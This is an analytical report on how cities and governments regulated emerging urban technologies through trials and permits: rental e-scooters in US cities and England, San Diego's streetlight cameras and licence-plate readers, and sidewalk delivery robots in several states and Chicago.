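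Santa Monica sued Bird soon after the launch, then settled and let it keep operating. In September 2018, the city began a 16-month trial with Bird, Lime, Lyft and Jump. Bird's application had ranked too low, but the city admitted it because it was a local firm, according to Harter (2021), in *Bird scooters to be booted out of Santa Monica*. Mason explains that a company could add scooters if each one averaged more than four rides a day, and had to remove some if the average fell below that. A company therefore needed 3,000 rides a day to keep 750 scooters on the street. The formula did not account for the people who had to walk around the scooters.

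LAist's *How Santa Monica Established Order From Scooter Chaos* reports that people took 2.67 million trips on scooters and electric bicycles in the trial's first full year. Riders said that 49 per cent of these trips replaced a car journey and more than a third replaced a walk. The city impounded over 1,200 devices during the trial, and the companies became quicker to deal with complaints. Officials conceded, however, that the police could not stop bad riding because there were too many scooters in too many places.

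The council extended the trial to May 2020 so that staff could design a second one. In 2021 a selection committee scored eight applicants for it. Bird came fourth, and the committee could have recommended four companies but recommended only Spin, Veo and Lyft. The city's chief mobility officer, Francie Stefan, accepted the recommendation. Subject to an appeal, Bird had to remove its scooters from its home city by 1 July. The first trial had allowed 2,500 scooters and 750 electric bicycles, while the second began with 900 scooters and 1,100 electric bicycles.

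Portland, Oregon, whose mayor had complained that Uber surrounded the city, set its scooter rules in advance and ran a trial from July to November 2018. Mason reports 700,369 trips on 2,043 scooters, or nearly three a day per scooter. The city published weekly figures on Twitter. It also found that some people avoided the scooters because they feared racial profiling or had not heard of the low-income discounts. For its second trial, it required companies to serve people without smartphones. Of these trials, Portland's is the clearest example of a city using what it learned.

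### What a permit changes

Mason writes, "Many cities employ scooter pilot programs to test regulations," which fairly describes all three. She lists recommended practices for fees, fleet caps, enforcement, data-sharing and fairness between neighbourhoods. A city that gets these right can make scooters much less of a nuisance. It can also get rid of a bad operator, which American cities rarely managed with Uber.

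The penalties Mason describes, from fines to the loss of a permit, all fall on individual companies. If every company complied fully and residents still decided they did not want scooters on their sidewalks, nothing in these rules would end the service. When Bird failed its test in Santa Monica and was removed, three other companies replaced it, so the service was locked in even though the company that started it had to leave.

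The evidence that cities collected also over-represented people who had chosen to ride scooters. Portland's finding that 62 per cent viewed scooters favourably came from a survey of about 4,500 riders. Santa Monica, however, ran a separate survey of the wider community.

Residents might well have approved of scooters if asked. In 2018 Populus, a transport data firm, surveyed 7,000 people in eleven large American cities and found that 70 per cent viewed scooters positively. Elected politicians did have some say, since San Francisco's supervisors voted for the permit system and Santa Monica's council voted to extend its trial. But a vote on permits decides how to run scooters and assumes that there will be some.

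### England's temporary permission

England first allowed rental e-scooters through trials. British law treats an e-scooter as a motor vehicle, and scooters could not meet the rules for one, so no rental company could operate legally. In July 2020 the Department for Transport exempted trial scooters from vehicle registration, vehicle tax and the approval process for new models. It allowed them in cycle lanes, recommended helmets but did not require them, and kept the power to withdraw its approval. Local councils applied to take part and signed agreements with operators. Riding a privately owned scooter on a public road remained illegal.

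The Department for Transport wanted to learn "whether and how to legislate", according to its *Second national evaluation of the rental e-scooter trials* (2025), the plan for its latest study. The trials were due to end in November 2021, but ministers have extended them five times. The department's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) gives a reason for each extension.

| Extended to | Stated reason |
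|---|---|
| March 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the start, so gathering evidence needed more time |
| November 2022 | The department had issued new guidance, intended to improve safety, in February 2022 |
| May 2024 | The department wanted to reflect on what further evidence it might need |
| May 2026 | To build on what it had learned about use, safety and the environment, and to study travel after the pandemic |
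| May 2028 | To fill gaps in the evidence on safety, the effect of local conditions and the government's new "missions" |

A 16-month trial has been extended to nearly eight years. The pandemic is a good reason for a four-month delay. The reason for the extension to May 2024 is odder, because the department had already been gathering evidence for two years and still wanted time to decide what evidence it needed. When it extended the trial to May 2026, the department added that scooters were becoming "more embedded in public life". It treated this as a reason to keep studying them, whereas Collingridge would have called it entrenchment and taken it as a warning. The latest extension is meant to inform "how to legislate", with no mention of whether to. That may be loose drafting, since the department's study plan from the same month still included "whether", but ministers' later statements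 fit the shorter wording.

### Results that arrive late

The engineering firm Arup and two partners carried out the first national evaluation, which covered 32 trials up to December 2021. The government published it on 15 December 2022, together with the Department for Transport's *Government response to the e-scooter trials evaluation report* (2022). By then the trials already had permission to run until May 2024, according to Move Electric's *E-scooter trials report* (2022). Ministers had therefore made three of the five extensions before the public saw any national results.

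The findings were mixed. Of all e-scooter trips, 12 per cent replaced a car or taxi in March 2021 and 21 per cent did that December, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electric Scooters* (2025). But 42 per cent of the December trips replaced a walk, so they did not reduce traffic and gave riders less exercise. Riders and others suffered 13 casualties per million miles, compared with 3.9 for bicycles, according to an answer in UK Parliament's *Electric Scooters*. The government advised caution in comparing the two rates, because scooters were new and most collisions involved inexperienced riders. A council could have used these figures to justify either continuing or stopping, and the department had not said in advance which result would count as failure.

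A second evaluation began in 2025. The department expected to publish it in 2026, but in May of that year a minister at the Department for Transport (2026) told a coroner that it would be published in early 2027. Researchers will study where collisions happen, which journeys scooters replace and how they affect people who don't ride, and they will survey residents as well as users. They will also study what helps councils secure "local democratic support" and "commercial viability". This would be useful to a council that wants a scooter scheme, but it treats public support as something councils can produce through good management, when a trial could have been used to find out whether that support existed.

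Meanwhile the service has grown. London's trial entered its third phase in 2026, with Lime and the Swedish company Voi as operators. *London's e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending* (Musa, 2026) reports six million journeys in the second phase, which lasted nearly three years, and more than 340,000 in July 2026. Nobody has died in a rental scooter crash in London. Serious injuries fell from one in 100,000 trips in the first phase to one in 250,000, then rose to about one in 140,000. *e-scooter expansion* (Wyatt, 2026) reports that people around Bristol and Bath have taken 16 million trips on rental scooters and bicycles since 2020, and that the regional authority was preparing a tender to continue and expand the scheme beyond 2027. National permission for the scooters ends in May 2028, so the authority is assuming it will be renewed or replaced.

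### The scooters outside the trial

Most of the scooters on British roads are probably not part of the trials. Shops can legally sell private scooters if they make clear that customers may ride them only on private land. Allchorne, Folan and colleagues (2026), in *Private E-scooters back on the agenda as minister calls for updated laws*, cite estimates of more than one million private scooters. These cannot be insured, so a fund for the victims of uninsured drivers has to compensate the people they injure. In 2024, incidents involving rented and private e-scooters caused 1,339 casualties, and six people died. Jervis, in *Child injuries from E-scooters are up tenfold!*, reports that the vast majority of the injured children were on private scooters.

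The trials provide little evidence about any of this. A trial scooter has a speed limit of 15.5 mph, insurance, a company to maintain it and a rider with a driving licence. The hardest question for a new law is what to do about scooters with none of these, and lawmakers will not be able to answer it from eight years of rental data.

Roger Geffen of the charity Cycling UK, in *Striking the balance on e-scooters*, feared that hasty rule changes for the trials had let a genie out of the bottle. In February 2026 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, used the same metaphor for private scooters and said the law needed to change. Private scooters seem to have spread alongside the trials rather than because of them. Geffen noted that scooters had been appearing on British streets over the previous year, and they spread through much of Europe without an English-style trial. While the government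 ran a cautious experiment with rental scooters, buyers of private ones went ahead without permission, much as Uber had, except that no single company was behind it.

### Lock-in, indecision or both?

Ministers have promised a law for years. In early 2023 Baroness Vere, then a transport minister, told the House of Lords that scooters would get their own legal category when parliamentary time allowed. The King's Speech that November, which set out the government's planned laws, included nothing on scooters. Labour's first Transport Secretary, Louise Haigh, said in November 2024 that regulation was "clearly required" (Carey, 2024, *UK moves closer towards e-scooter legalisation*). The King's Speech of May 2026 left scooters out again. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport relating to micromobility* (2026) summarises a letter in which the roads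 minister, Simon Lightwood, said there was too little parliamentary time. He promised to consult on detailed proposals over the following year and to legislate before the next election.

The extension of the trials to 2028 looks like indecision, and the operators agree. In *Voi calls for a timeframe for e-scooter legislation*, Harry Foskin of Voi wrote that it "needs to be the last". If the companies had captured the government, they would presumably have got their law by now. Some local trials have also ended. The first evaluation covered 32 trials, and only 18 were live by July 2025, so councils can evidently stop a trial they no longer want.

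But nationally the trials have an end date, which ministers have postponed five times. Musa points out that letting the trials lapse would force the rental companies out of the country. In January 2026 a minister, quoted by Westminster Brief, said that the latest extension would give industry the certainty it needed "to continue investing in our trials". The companies' investment had become a reason to extend trials that were supposed to show whether those companies should operate in the country.

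Lock-in explains why ministers don't let the trials lapse, and they don't replace them with a law because of indecision. An example with made-up numbers shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose we score the drawbacks of each option for a government. An extension scores 1, for criticism and uncertainty. Letting the trials lapse scores 3, because riders lose a service and companies leave. Passing a law scores 5, for parliamentary time and political risk. A minister who compares the three will extend, and so will the next one. After five extensions the drawbacks add up to 5, as much as passing a law at the outset, and the country still has no law.

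Waiting can be sensible when there is something to learn. Jesse Norman, then a transport minister, told a House of Commons committee that the government would have to consider developments in Europe, such as the Paris referendum on rental scooters and night-time bans elsewhere. Several countries that began with loose rules have since tightened them, and Britain can copy the later versions. This argument still works for details such as helmets and insurance, but not for the main question of whether to legalise scooters, because the government has committed itself to legal routes for them before seeing the results of its second evaluation. The public will have a say on the regulations, but by then the scooters will have been on the streets for at least seven years.

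The timetable is also tight. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, said in June 2026 that the government would consult on scooters "in the next few months", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026). The consultation that opened that November covers rental bicycles, according to the Department for Transport's *Shared cycle scheme licensing* (2026). The present Parliament can sit until 2029, so Lightwood could keep his promise and still miss the May 2028 deadline. His successors would then have to choose between a sixth extension and ending a service that people in London used 340,000 times in one month.

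## How did San Diego's streetlights become police cameras?

San Diego's streetlight cameras were less conspicuous than rental scooters, and officials did not meet residents to discuss how the police were using them until more than two years after the council approved them. The city has since shut its cameras down twice. It struggled to switch them off in 2020, but in 2026 the police lost access within a day of the vote.

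### A loan for better streetlights

General Electric (GE) wanted a place to test streetlights that staff could brighten or dim remotely and that would collect anonymous data, and a pilot began in San Diego's East Village in 2014. In December 2016, the city's Environmental Services Department asked the council to extend the system citywide. GE offered to finance the expansion with a $30 million loan, which the city would repay over 13 years from its energy savings.

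Voice of San Diego, a local news organisation, reconstructed the decision in 2019. Staff recommended "immediate action", and the hearings lasted only a few minutes. Council members mostly discussed the interest rate and maintenance. Nobody asked about a page in their documents that listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" among the sensors' uses, next to "Parking" and "Pedestrian Planning". Scott Sherman, who voted for the project, later said, "It's exactly how you shouldn't run a government." Councilman Chris Cate, who also voted for it, remembered that surveillance had come up at a briefing, where staff assured him that the police could not access the raw video.

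Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, argue that a close reading of the contract would have shown that video cameras were likely. The deal covered sensors in about 4,000 streetlights, and some 3,000 cameras went up. Officials instead told San Diegans about energy efficiency and an open data portal with public figures on traffic and the environment. The project's director told the press that the cameras did not currently capture video. In Toronto, by contrast, residents debated the data plans for Quayside, a proposed district full of sensors, before anybody built it.

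### From counting cars to solving crimes

The police took more than a year to realise that the streetlights had cameras, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune history of the system that appears in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, a local group that works with immigrants and refugees, campaigned against the cameras. In 2018, officers investigating a killing found that a camera overlooked the scene. Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon told Voice of San Diego that he was "hooked" from then on. By the end of the year the police had direct access to the network, and they eventually used its video in more than 200 investigations.

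The police also wrote their own rules and posted them online in March 2019. The police chief decided who could watch the footage, an outside company logged who did, and the system deleted recordings after five days. These were real safeguards, but no elected body had set them. Cate and Sherman did not learn that the police were using the cameras until a reporter called.

This is a standard example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than those it was approved for. Goodman and Paul think this description understates the city's responsibility. They call the case "no subterfuge, just surrender" because the contract allowed police use from the start. The city attorney confirmed in a January 2020 report that the sensors were collecting data for public safety, among other purposes. Both accounts seem right. The council approved a document that permitted police use, but its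 members thought they were buying lights, and staff had told at least one of them that police use was impossible. If they wanted to rule it out, they needed to do so before signing.

The police then widened their use of the footage. Genevieve Jones-Wright, a community activist, said it was supposed to help only with certain serious crimes, but that officers were also using it for vandalism. In May and June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the police accessed the system at least 35 times in five days. Some of those searches concerned looting and misdemeanour property damage.

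### Why the cameras were hard to switch off

The city let its contract for the sensors expire in June 2020, but the vendor agreed to leave the cameras on for the police. In September, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered a shutdown until the council passed a surveillance law. The Union-Tribune dates the end of the system to that summer, but Goodman and Paul wrote in November that the data was apparently still flowing.

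The immediate obstacle was that San Diego could not disable the cameras without turning off the streetlights, which nobody wanted to give up. GE had advertised the sensors as designed to blend in, and putting everything into one fixture made them discreet as well as hard to remove.

Ubicquia, which had bought the business from GE's subsidiary, could have separated the cameras from the lights but refused to do so until the city had paid everything it owed. An internal city memo had already reported poor oversight, poor training and large unexpected costs. The project was supposed to pay for itself, but it left the city with debts that gave Ubicquia a say in whether the mayor's order took effect.

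The vendor also owned all the "processed data", the information its software derived from the sensors, while city agencies had access to the underlying data. In 2019 a candidate for city attorney accused GE of selling personal data. GE and the city denied it, but the contract did let the vendor use its analytics and make them available to others. These rights mattered less than the wiring in keeping the cameras on, but they gave the vendor a commercial reason to keep collecting data. Ending the service would not have let the city take back the processed data the vendor already owned.

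Finally, the police had come to depend on the footage. The department was reportedly willing to pay $7 million to run the network itself for a few years. Uber had to organize petitions through its app before politicians would listen to its riders, but a police department already has access to the mayor. Mayor Faulconer regretted the shutdown, tweeting that the cameras had caught killers and exonerated innocent people, and he blamed the council for failing to pass a policy.

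### A law for new tools and a queue for old ones

The protests produced TRUST SD, a coalition of civil rights groups and technologists, which pushed for a law. The council backed a draft unanimously in November 2020, but six employee unions, including the police union, used their right to review it, and the council did not give it final approval until 2022. Under the TRUST ordinance, a department that wants a surveillance tool must write an impact report and a policy for its use, and present them in all nine council districts. A new Privacy Advisory Board then advises the council, which votes on the tool. The council also reviews every approved tool each year.

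The law also covered tools already in use, and getting those approved proved much harder. City staff counted more than 300 of them, and the ordinance gave departments one year to do it. *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023) reports that by July 2023, two months before the deadline, no tool had completed the full process. Chloe Madison, an adviser to the mayor, pointed out that presenting 300 tools in each of nine districts meant about 2,700 community meetings. The council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to 2026. It also exempted internal administrative databases, such as software for tracking job applicants.

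Without the extension, the city would probably have had to pause tools that staff used every day, so the vote was hard to avoid. But it let departments keep using old tools until somebody found time to examine them, while they had to justify new ones before using them. The law therefore allowed the kind of path dependence it was intended to counter.

The streetlight cameras were off, so they had to go through the new process. In March 2023 the police proposed 500 cameras with automated licence plate readers, which the first network did not have. A plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, adds it to a searchable database with its make, colour and bumper stickers, and can alert officers when a stolen car goes by. The Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to reject the plan because the police had provided too little meaningful information. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight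 cameras* reports that in August the council approved the cameras by 7–2 and the plate readers by 6–3. Members of the majority argued that the city had followed its new law and that the law was working.

This time the public debated the new cameras before they went up, and the supporters won. But the city chose the supplier without competing bids. On 29 September 2023 it signed a sole-source contract with Ubicquia, the same company that had refused to separate the old cameras from the lights. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplied the plate readers as Ubicquia's subcontractor.

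### The police case

By December 2025 the police credited the plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*. The department counted more than 420 arrests and said it had recovered at least 20 firearms and $5.8 million in stolen property, including 440 vehicles. Vehicle theft fell by 20 per cent between 2023 and 2024, the year the readers arrived. The police put the cost of installing, activating and relocating the equipment at about $3.5 million. By October 2026 Police Chief Scott Wahl cited more than 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders.

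Cameras can also protect people from the police. Footage from the original streetlights helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man outside the jail.

The figures show that officers used the readers often, but not how many of the cases they would have solved anyway. The police said the readers had assisted with 11 homicides, for example, and the Privacy Advisory Board asked how many homicides the city had in a year. The fall in vehicle theft is also weak evidence on its own, because the police did not compare San Diego with similar cities that had no readers. Still, in December 2025 every council member acknowledged that the technology was effective, including those who opposed it. Sean Elo-Rivera said he would not deny the effectiveness of "watching everyone, all the time".

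### Advice, votes and an exemption

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board reviewed the plate readers again in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), a memo of 5 November, and advised the council to stop using them until the police had made several changes. The police were to get a written statement from Flock that it had complied with the city's policy and shared no data beyond what the police had already reported. They were also to review Flock's security audits, which nobody at the city appeared to be reading, and to answer residents' complaints properly. In 2024, a configuration error had briefly let other California police agencies search San Diego's data.

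In another version of the memo with the same date, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board recommended approving the readers on condition that the police made the changes. The two versions contain much the same improvements, but they differ on whether the readers can be on in the meantime. The police have more reason to finish the paperwork quickly if the readers are off until it is done.

The council's public safety committee unanimously disregarded the advice to stop. In December the full council spent nearly six hours on 54 police technologies, and hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the plate readers. Members approved 52 unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3. The next day council leaders LaCava and Lee asked the police to look at other plate-reader vendors (*Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, 2025). Changing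 vendors would have addressed distrust of Flock but not objections to plate readers themselves.

The same month, the police signed a contract for another Flock product without telling the privacy board. Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* describes Flock Nova as a platform that combines a department's video, emergency calls, records and evidence with data from other agencies. The first year was a free pilot, after which Nova would cost $230,000 a year. The police said Nova did not need review because the ordinance exempts software that analyses data from approved tools. They also said Nova would not have drawn on plate-reader data, and that they had never activated it and had no plans to.

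An exemption like this spares a council from voting on routine software. But software that links separate records can reveal much more about a person than any of the records could alone, and the police decided that the exemption applied. The board's chair, Tim Blood, said, "If something is exempt it never gets to us." The board learned of the contract from a reporter, much as Cate and Sherman had learned about the streetlights seven years earlier.

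### The vote to switch off

Opposition grew during 2026, partly because of the Trump administration's immigration raids. In April the privacy board decided to report on the plate readers separately from the other 53 police technologies. But KPBS's *San Diego City Council could cancel Flock contract following alleged SDPD misuse* (2026) reports that a majority of the council was still voting to continue the contract about five months before November.

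In October a council committee voted 4–0 to stop using the readers. Another member, Stephen Whitburn, had also withdrawn his support. That made five opponents on a council of nine, one short of the six votes needed to override a veto by Mayor Todd Gloria, who supported the readers, according to the Union-Tribune article in PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026). The annual review therefore favoured whatever was already in place. Under a sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless it is renewed, those five could have ended the programme by refusing to renew it.

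In November it emerged that the police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department said it had used the readers in six such investigations and that its policy allowed this. As with the streetlights, the written rules allowed a use that council members had not expected. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), two more members switched sides, which made the majority veto-proof. Gloria said he would not use his veto, and the council president moved the annual review forward from December to 16 November.

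| Vote on continuing or approving | Streetlight cameras (for–against) | Plate readers (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 7–2 | 6–3 |
| December 2025 | 6–2 | 5–3 |
| November 2026 | 2–5 | 0–7 |

By noon the next day, only two police officers still had access, so that they could wind the system down. Flock disconnected its service that week. KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) puts the value of the agreement with Ubicquia and Flock at $2 million a year. Ubicquia agreed to take the cameras down at no cost, and the city expects them to be gone by 1 February 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026). San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of fixed plate readers.

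Giving up the technology was much easier than in 2020 because nobody had to choose between cameras and street lighting, and the vendor cooperated. The police relied on it as much as ever, but that was evidently not enough to keep it in place.

The ordinance contributed to the council's decision to stop using the cameras. It required a vote on them every year, which gave members who had changed their minds a chance to vote against them. But the council had twice overruled the privacy board, and the outcome changed because of immigration politics, a persistent campaign and news of misuse. On the evening it voted to stop, the council also renewed dozens of other police technologies.

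### How other cities got out

Several Californian cities had already left Flock. In Mountain View, the police chief disclosed in early 2026 that unauthorised agencies had been searching the city's plate data for more than a year. In response, the council voted unanimously the following month to end the contract, as San José Spotlight (2026) reported. Santa Cruz had voted 6–1 to leave because of similar breaches. Lookout, a local news site, noted that the city's contract allowed termination on 30 days' notice, which made it easy to act quickly.

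Santa Barbara's council chose not to renew the city's Flock contract, although there had been no local scandal. The police had used 12 Flock cameras since late 2023, and the chief, Kelly Gordon, said that they had never shared data with outside agencies or misused it. According to Noozhawk, another local news site, she credited the cameras with an 11 per cent increase in solved violent crimes and a 9 per cent increase in solved hit-and-runs. She recommended switching to Verkada, whose system keeps footage within one organisation, but the council declined that too for the time being. It will probably review its policy in early 2027. Staff warned that giving up plate readers entirely would mean repealing a policy that also covers the city's downtown and waterfront car parks, so this bundling may make a full exit harder.

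Timothy Simmons, the police chief of Richmond, near San Francisco, switched off the city's licence-plate readers in November 2025 after finding that a national search feature had exposed its data to outside agencies. On 17 March 2026 the council voted 4–3 to turn them back on until the end of the year (Richmondside, 2026). Simmons had told the council that car thefts rose by 33 per cent without the readers, from 129 in the first two months of 2025 to 172 in the same months of 2026. The department's figures for whole winters are less clear.

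| December to February | Vehicle thefts | Plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 305 | not yet in use |
| 2022–23 | 251 | introduced in early 2023 |
| 2023–24 | 335 | on |
| 2024–25 | 213 | on |
| 2025–26 | 256 | off |

Thefts were highest in a winter when the readers were on, and the winter without them was close to the middle of the range. Councilwoman Sue Wilson also pointed out that thefts had risen from 68 in November 2024 to 103 in November 2025, and suggested that much of that rise came before the shutdown. Five winters are too few to show whether the readers prevent theft, but they do not support a claim of 33 per cent.

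Vice Mayor Doria Robinson voted to restore the service even though she called Flock untrustworthy. She argued that Richmond's residents would be under surveillance as soon as they drove into neighbouring cities, which had the cameras, and that criminals might be drawn to a city without them. In Arthur's terms, each neighbour that adopts the technology increases the disadvantage of going without it. Richmond had also paused the service without ending the contract, so restoring the service took only one vote. If the city had ended the contract, as Mountain View did, supporters would have had to win approval for a new one.

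San Jose responded to the same worries in March 2026 by keeping its 500 Flock cameras but cutting the time it stores plate data from a year to 30 days, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). San Diego had a 30-day limit from the beginning, but that did not save its programme.

Such exits remain uncommon. KPBS counted 20 places in the United States that voted in 2025 to disable, reject or terminate Flock's technology, while Flock says more than 5,000 communities use it, a ratio of less than one in 250. Many of the others may be satisfied with the cameras, and some may never have voted on them.

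## Who decides whether delivery robots may use sidewalks?

Delivery robots are easier to spot than the cameras in San Diego's streetlights, which few people there noticed. A delivery robot is a wheeled box, often about the size of a beer cooler, that carries food or groceries along the sidewalk from a shop to a customer. Some steer themselves, and remote workers help guide others by camera.

Delivery robots get permission to use American sidewalks in two main ways. In some states, legislators have passed laws that classify them as "personal delivery devices", allow them on sidewalks and limit what cities can do about them. Elsewhere, cities give permission, usually through a pilot program.

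### State law first, robots later

Virginia passed the first state law on sidewalk delivery robots in 2017, after its legislators worked on the bills with Starship Technologies, a robot company led by two founders of Skype. *Rolling robots could soon be making deliveries in Virginia* (Rankin, 2017) describes the company's demonstration at the state Capitol on 25 January. Starship's lobbyist wanted to settle whether the law would treat the robot, which could carry 22 pounds, as a motor vehicle. The governor signed one of the bills on 24 February, according to Starship Technologies' *Virginia Passes Pioneering State-Wide Legislation to Allow Personal Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017). The company planned to start a pilot in Virginia only after the law passed, so legislators could not use the pilot's results when they wrote the law.

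The bills drew little public debate. Each robot had nine cameras, but the director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia told Rankin that her group had not been following the bills.

Virginia's first delivery robot law let localities ban the robots, according to the summary in LegiScan's *VA HB2016* (2017). Its original text, in Justia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017), required an operator to control or monitor each one. A 2020 bill would have ended local power over the robots, but Virginia's counties negotiated to keep the right to ban them from designated sidewalks, according to VACo's *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*. The counties had less success with the weight limit. The bill initially raised it from 50 pounds to 200, and the act that passed raised it to 500, according to LegiScan's *VA SB758* (2020), so within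 three years the same legal category covered machines ten times as heavy. The current section of the Code of Virginia, *Personal delivery devices*, gives robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on sidewalks and no longer requires anyone to monitor them.

At least 23 states had some kind of robot law by the end of 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive. Carl Hansen, who handles government relations for the robot company Coco, said the laws vary depending on which company led the push for them. The early laws Starship sought suited its small robot, and Amazon and FedEx then sought laws for larger ones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in the Teamsters' *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* (2020) that well-placed companies wanted to shape the rules "before everyone starts talking about it". The robot companies acted earlier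 than Uber, which won its state laws after it had riders to mobilise.

Companies don't always get the laws they want. Kansas's governor vetoed a robot bill in 2022 because it left liability and enforcement unsettled. Legalising the robots also doesn't guarantee a delivery service. Pennsylvania legalised them in 2020, and in late 2021 Kiwibot tried them in a Pittsburgh neighbourhood, where cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped them. The robots completed four real deliveries and 972 simulated ones, and Kiwibot decided against a rollout.

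### What can Philadelphia do?

Under the 2020 law, Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, has sole power to authorise delivery robots. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* explains that the robots count as pedestrians, though they must yield to human pedestrians. They may weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks. For the first 180 days an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot, and in the second phase remote monitoring is enough. On 5 September 2025, PennDOT authorised Avride, which makes the robots that Uber Eats uses in Philadelphia, to operate in the city. Seven weeks later, PennDOT listed Avride there in the second phase. Avride had held an authorisation in State College, a university town, since January.

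The city has limited power over delivery robots. The state statute, published by FindLaw as *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8517. Local regulation*, lets a municipality ban them from a road or pedestrian area if it finds, after consulting the operator, that they would be a hazard there. A municipality may also open some faster roads to them, but otherwise it "may not regulate" how they operate. The operator must give 30 days' notice but does not need the city's consent.

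In March 2026, Uber's robots began delivering in a rectangle of Center City, Philadelphia's downtown, for about two dozen restaurants that had volunteered. Restaurant owners told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks*) that Uber then quietly added the area's other restaurants, which had to opt out if they objected.

Councilmember Jeffery Young introduced a bill to charge delivery companies $1,000 for each robot delivery, which would in effect end the service. A court could easily treat the charge as forbidden regulation, especially since Young told the council that "we need to regulate that a little bit more". State Representative Ben Waxman instead asked the council to use the hazard clause to ban or limit the robots on the most crowded sidewalks.

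Waxman's route is much safer legally, but it limits the grounds for a ban. Philadelphia's council can keep robots off a particular sidewalk because it is too dangerous, but not because residents don't want them or couriers would lose work. The council must also show that the hazard exists, when the companies hold most of the evidence. Arizona's cities have slightly more discretion. The Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* lets them bar robots from a specified zone, or from that zone during certain hours, to protect public health and safety.

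Young's bill had no hearing date as the council's summer recess approached. In October, the robots began delivering for two more food companies, Grubhub and Wonder, despite protests and vandalism (Cuffe, 2026, *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*).

### Chicago's slow start

Unlike Philadelphia's council, Chicago's had the power to decide whether robots could use sidewalks, and it used that power before any arrived. In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced an ordinance for a "small-scale" pilot, described in the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). Companies would receive nonrenewable two-year permits, and city departments would set the detailed terms. The transport department asked a testable question, whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". But a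 working group had also concluded that the pilot would keep Chicago competitive with other large cities, a claim that no evidence from the sidewalk could refute.

The council approved the pilot that year, but there was no visible activity for two years. The city licensed Coco in November 2024, and its robots began operating in the West Loop and Fulton Market, near downtown, the next month. Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats, launched 50 robots across 14 neighbourhoods in September 2025, with more than 100 restaurants. By early 2026, about 100 robots were running in the city.

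Residents began to organise within about three months of Serve's launch, more than three years after the ordinance. One of them, Josh Robertson, had liked the idea of robots until he met one while walking with his family and they instinctively got out of its way. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that he started a petition for a pause. The petition had more than 800 signatures when CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* covered it, and it later gathered thousands. Its supporters wanted the city to publish its findings on safety and disabled access, discuss them at a public hearing and set clear rules, all of which a pilot ought to provide anyway.

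Public debate began after one company had put robots in 14 neighbourhoods. The council had considered an ordinance and the mayor had announced it, so secrecy did not cause the delay. But in 2022 there were no robots for residents to see, and a small two-year trial gave them little reason to attend a meeting.

Most complaints were about robots that stopped in the middle of sidewalks or crosswalks, which was especially a problem for people using wheelchairs or walkers. Anthony Jonas tripped over a robot and needed stitches near his eye. In March 2026, two robots broke the glass of bus shelters within a week of each other.

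### The refusal in the 1st Ward

Early in 2026 both companies wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, which includes the Wicker Park and Logan Square neighbourhoods. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting on 2 February and then surveyed residents. He refused the expansion after 83.7 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan, according to the public radio station WBEZ (2026).

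Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that about 500 people answered the survey, in a ward of roughly 55,000. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings were probably overrepresented, and the survey cannot show what the whole ward thought. But it asked residents about the robots, which the city had not done before the robots came.

La Spata's refusal to let Coco expand also left its existing service in place, although some residents wanted no robots at all. He said he would not ask the company to "pull back from their limited pilot area" in the east of the ward, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026).

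Residents received Serve more warmly on the South Side. On 2 June, the company held a free lunch for nearly 100 people with 6th Ward Alderman Will Hall. Serve Robotics' *"Free Lunch on the Robots" Comes to Chicago's 6th Ward* says the company bought gift cards from local restaurants and used robots to introduce residents to the service. Its account includes the complaint that new technology tends to skip the South Side, which is a fair reason to want the robots there. In early December, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that Serve had expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, putting the service within reach of more than 48,000 residents.

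### Does the end date keep the choice open?

Chicago's pilot cannot continue past May 2027 unless the council acts. This is in effect a sunset clause, and it puts the burden of winning a vote on the robots' supporters. In San Diego, by contrast, five opponents on the nine-member council could not have shut off the license plate readers over the mayor's veto.

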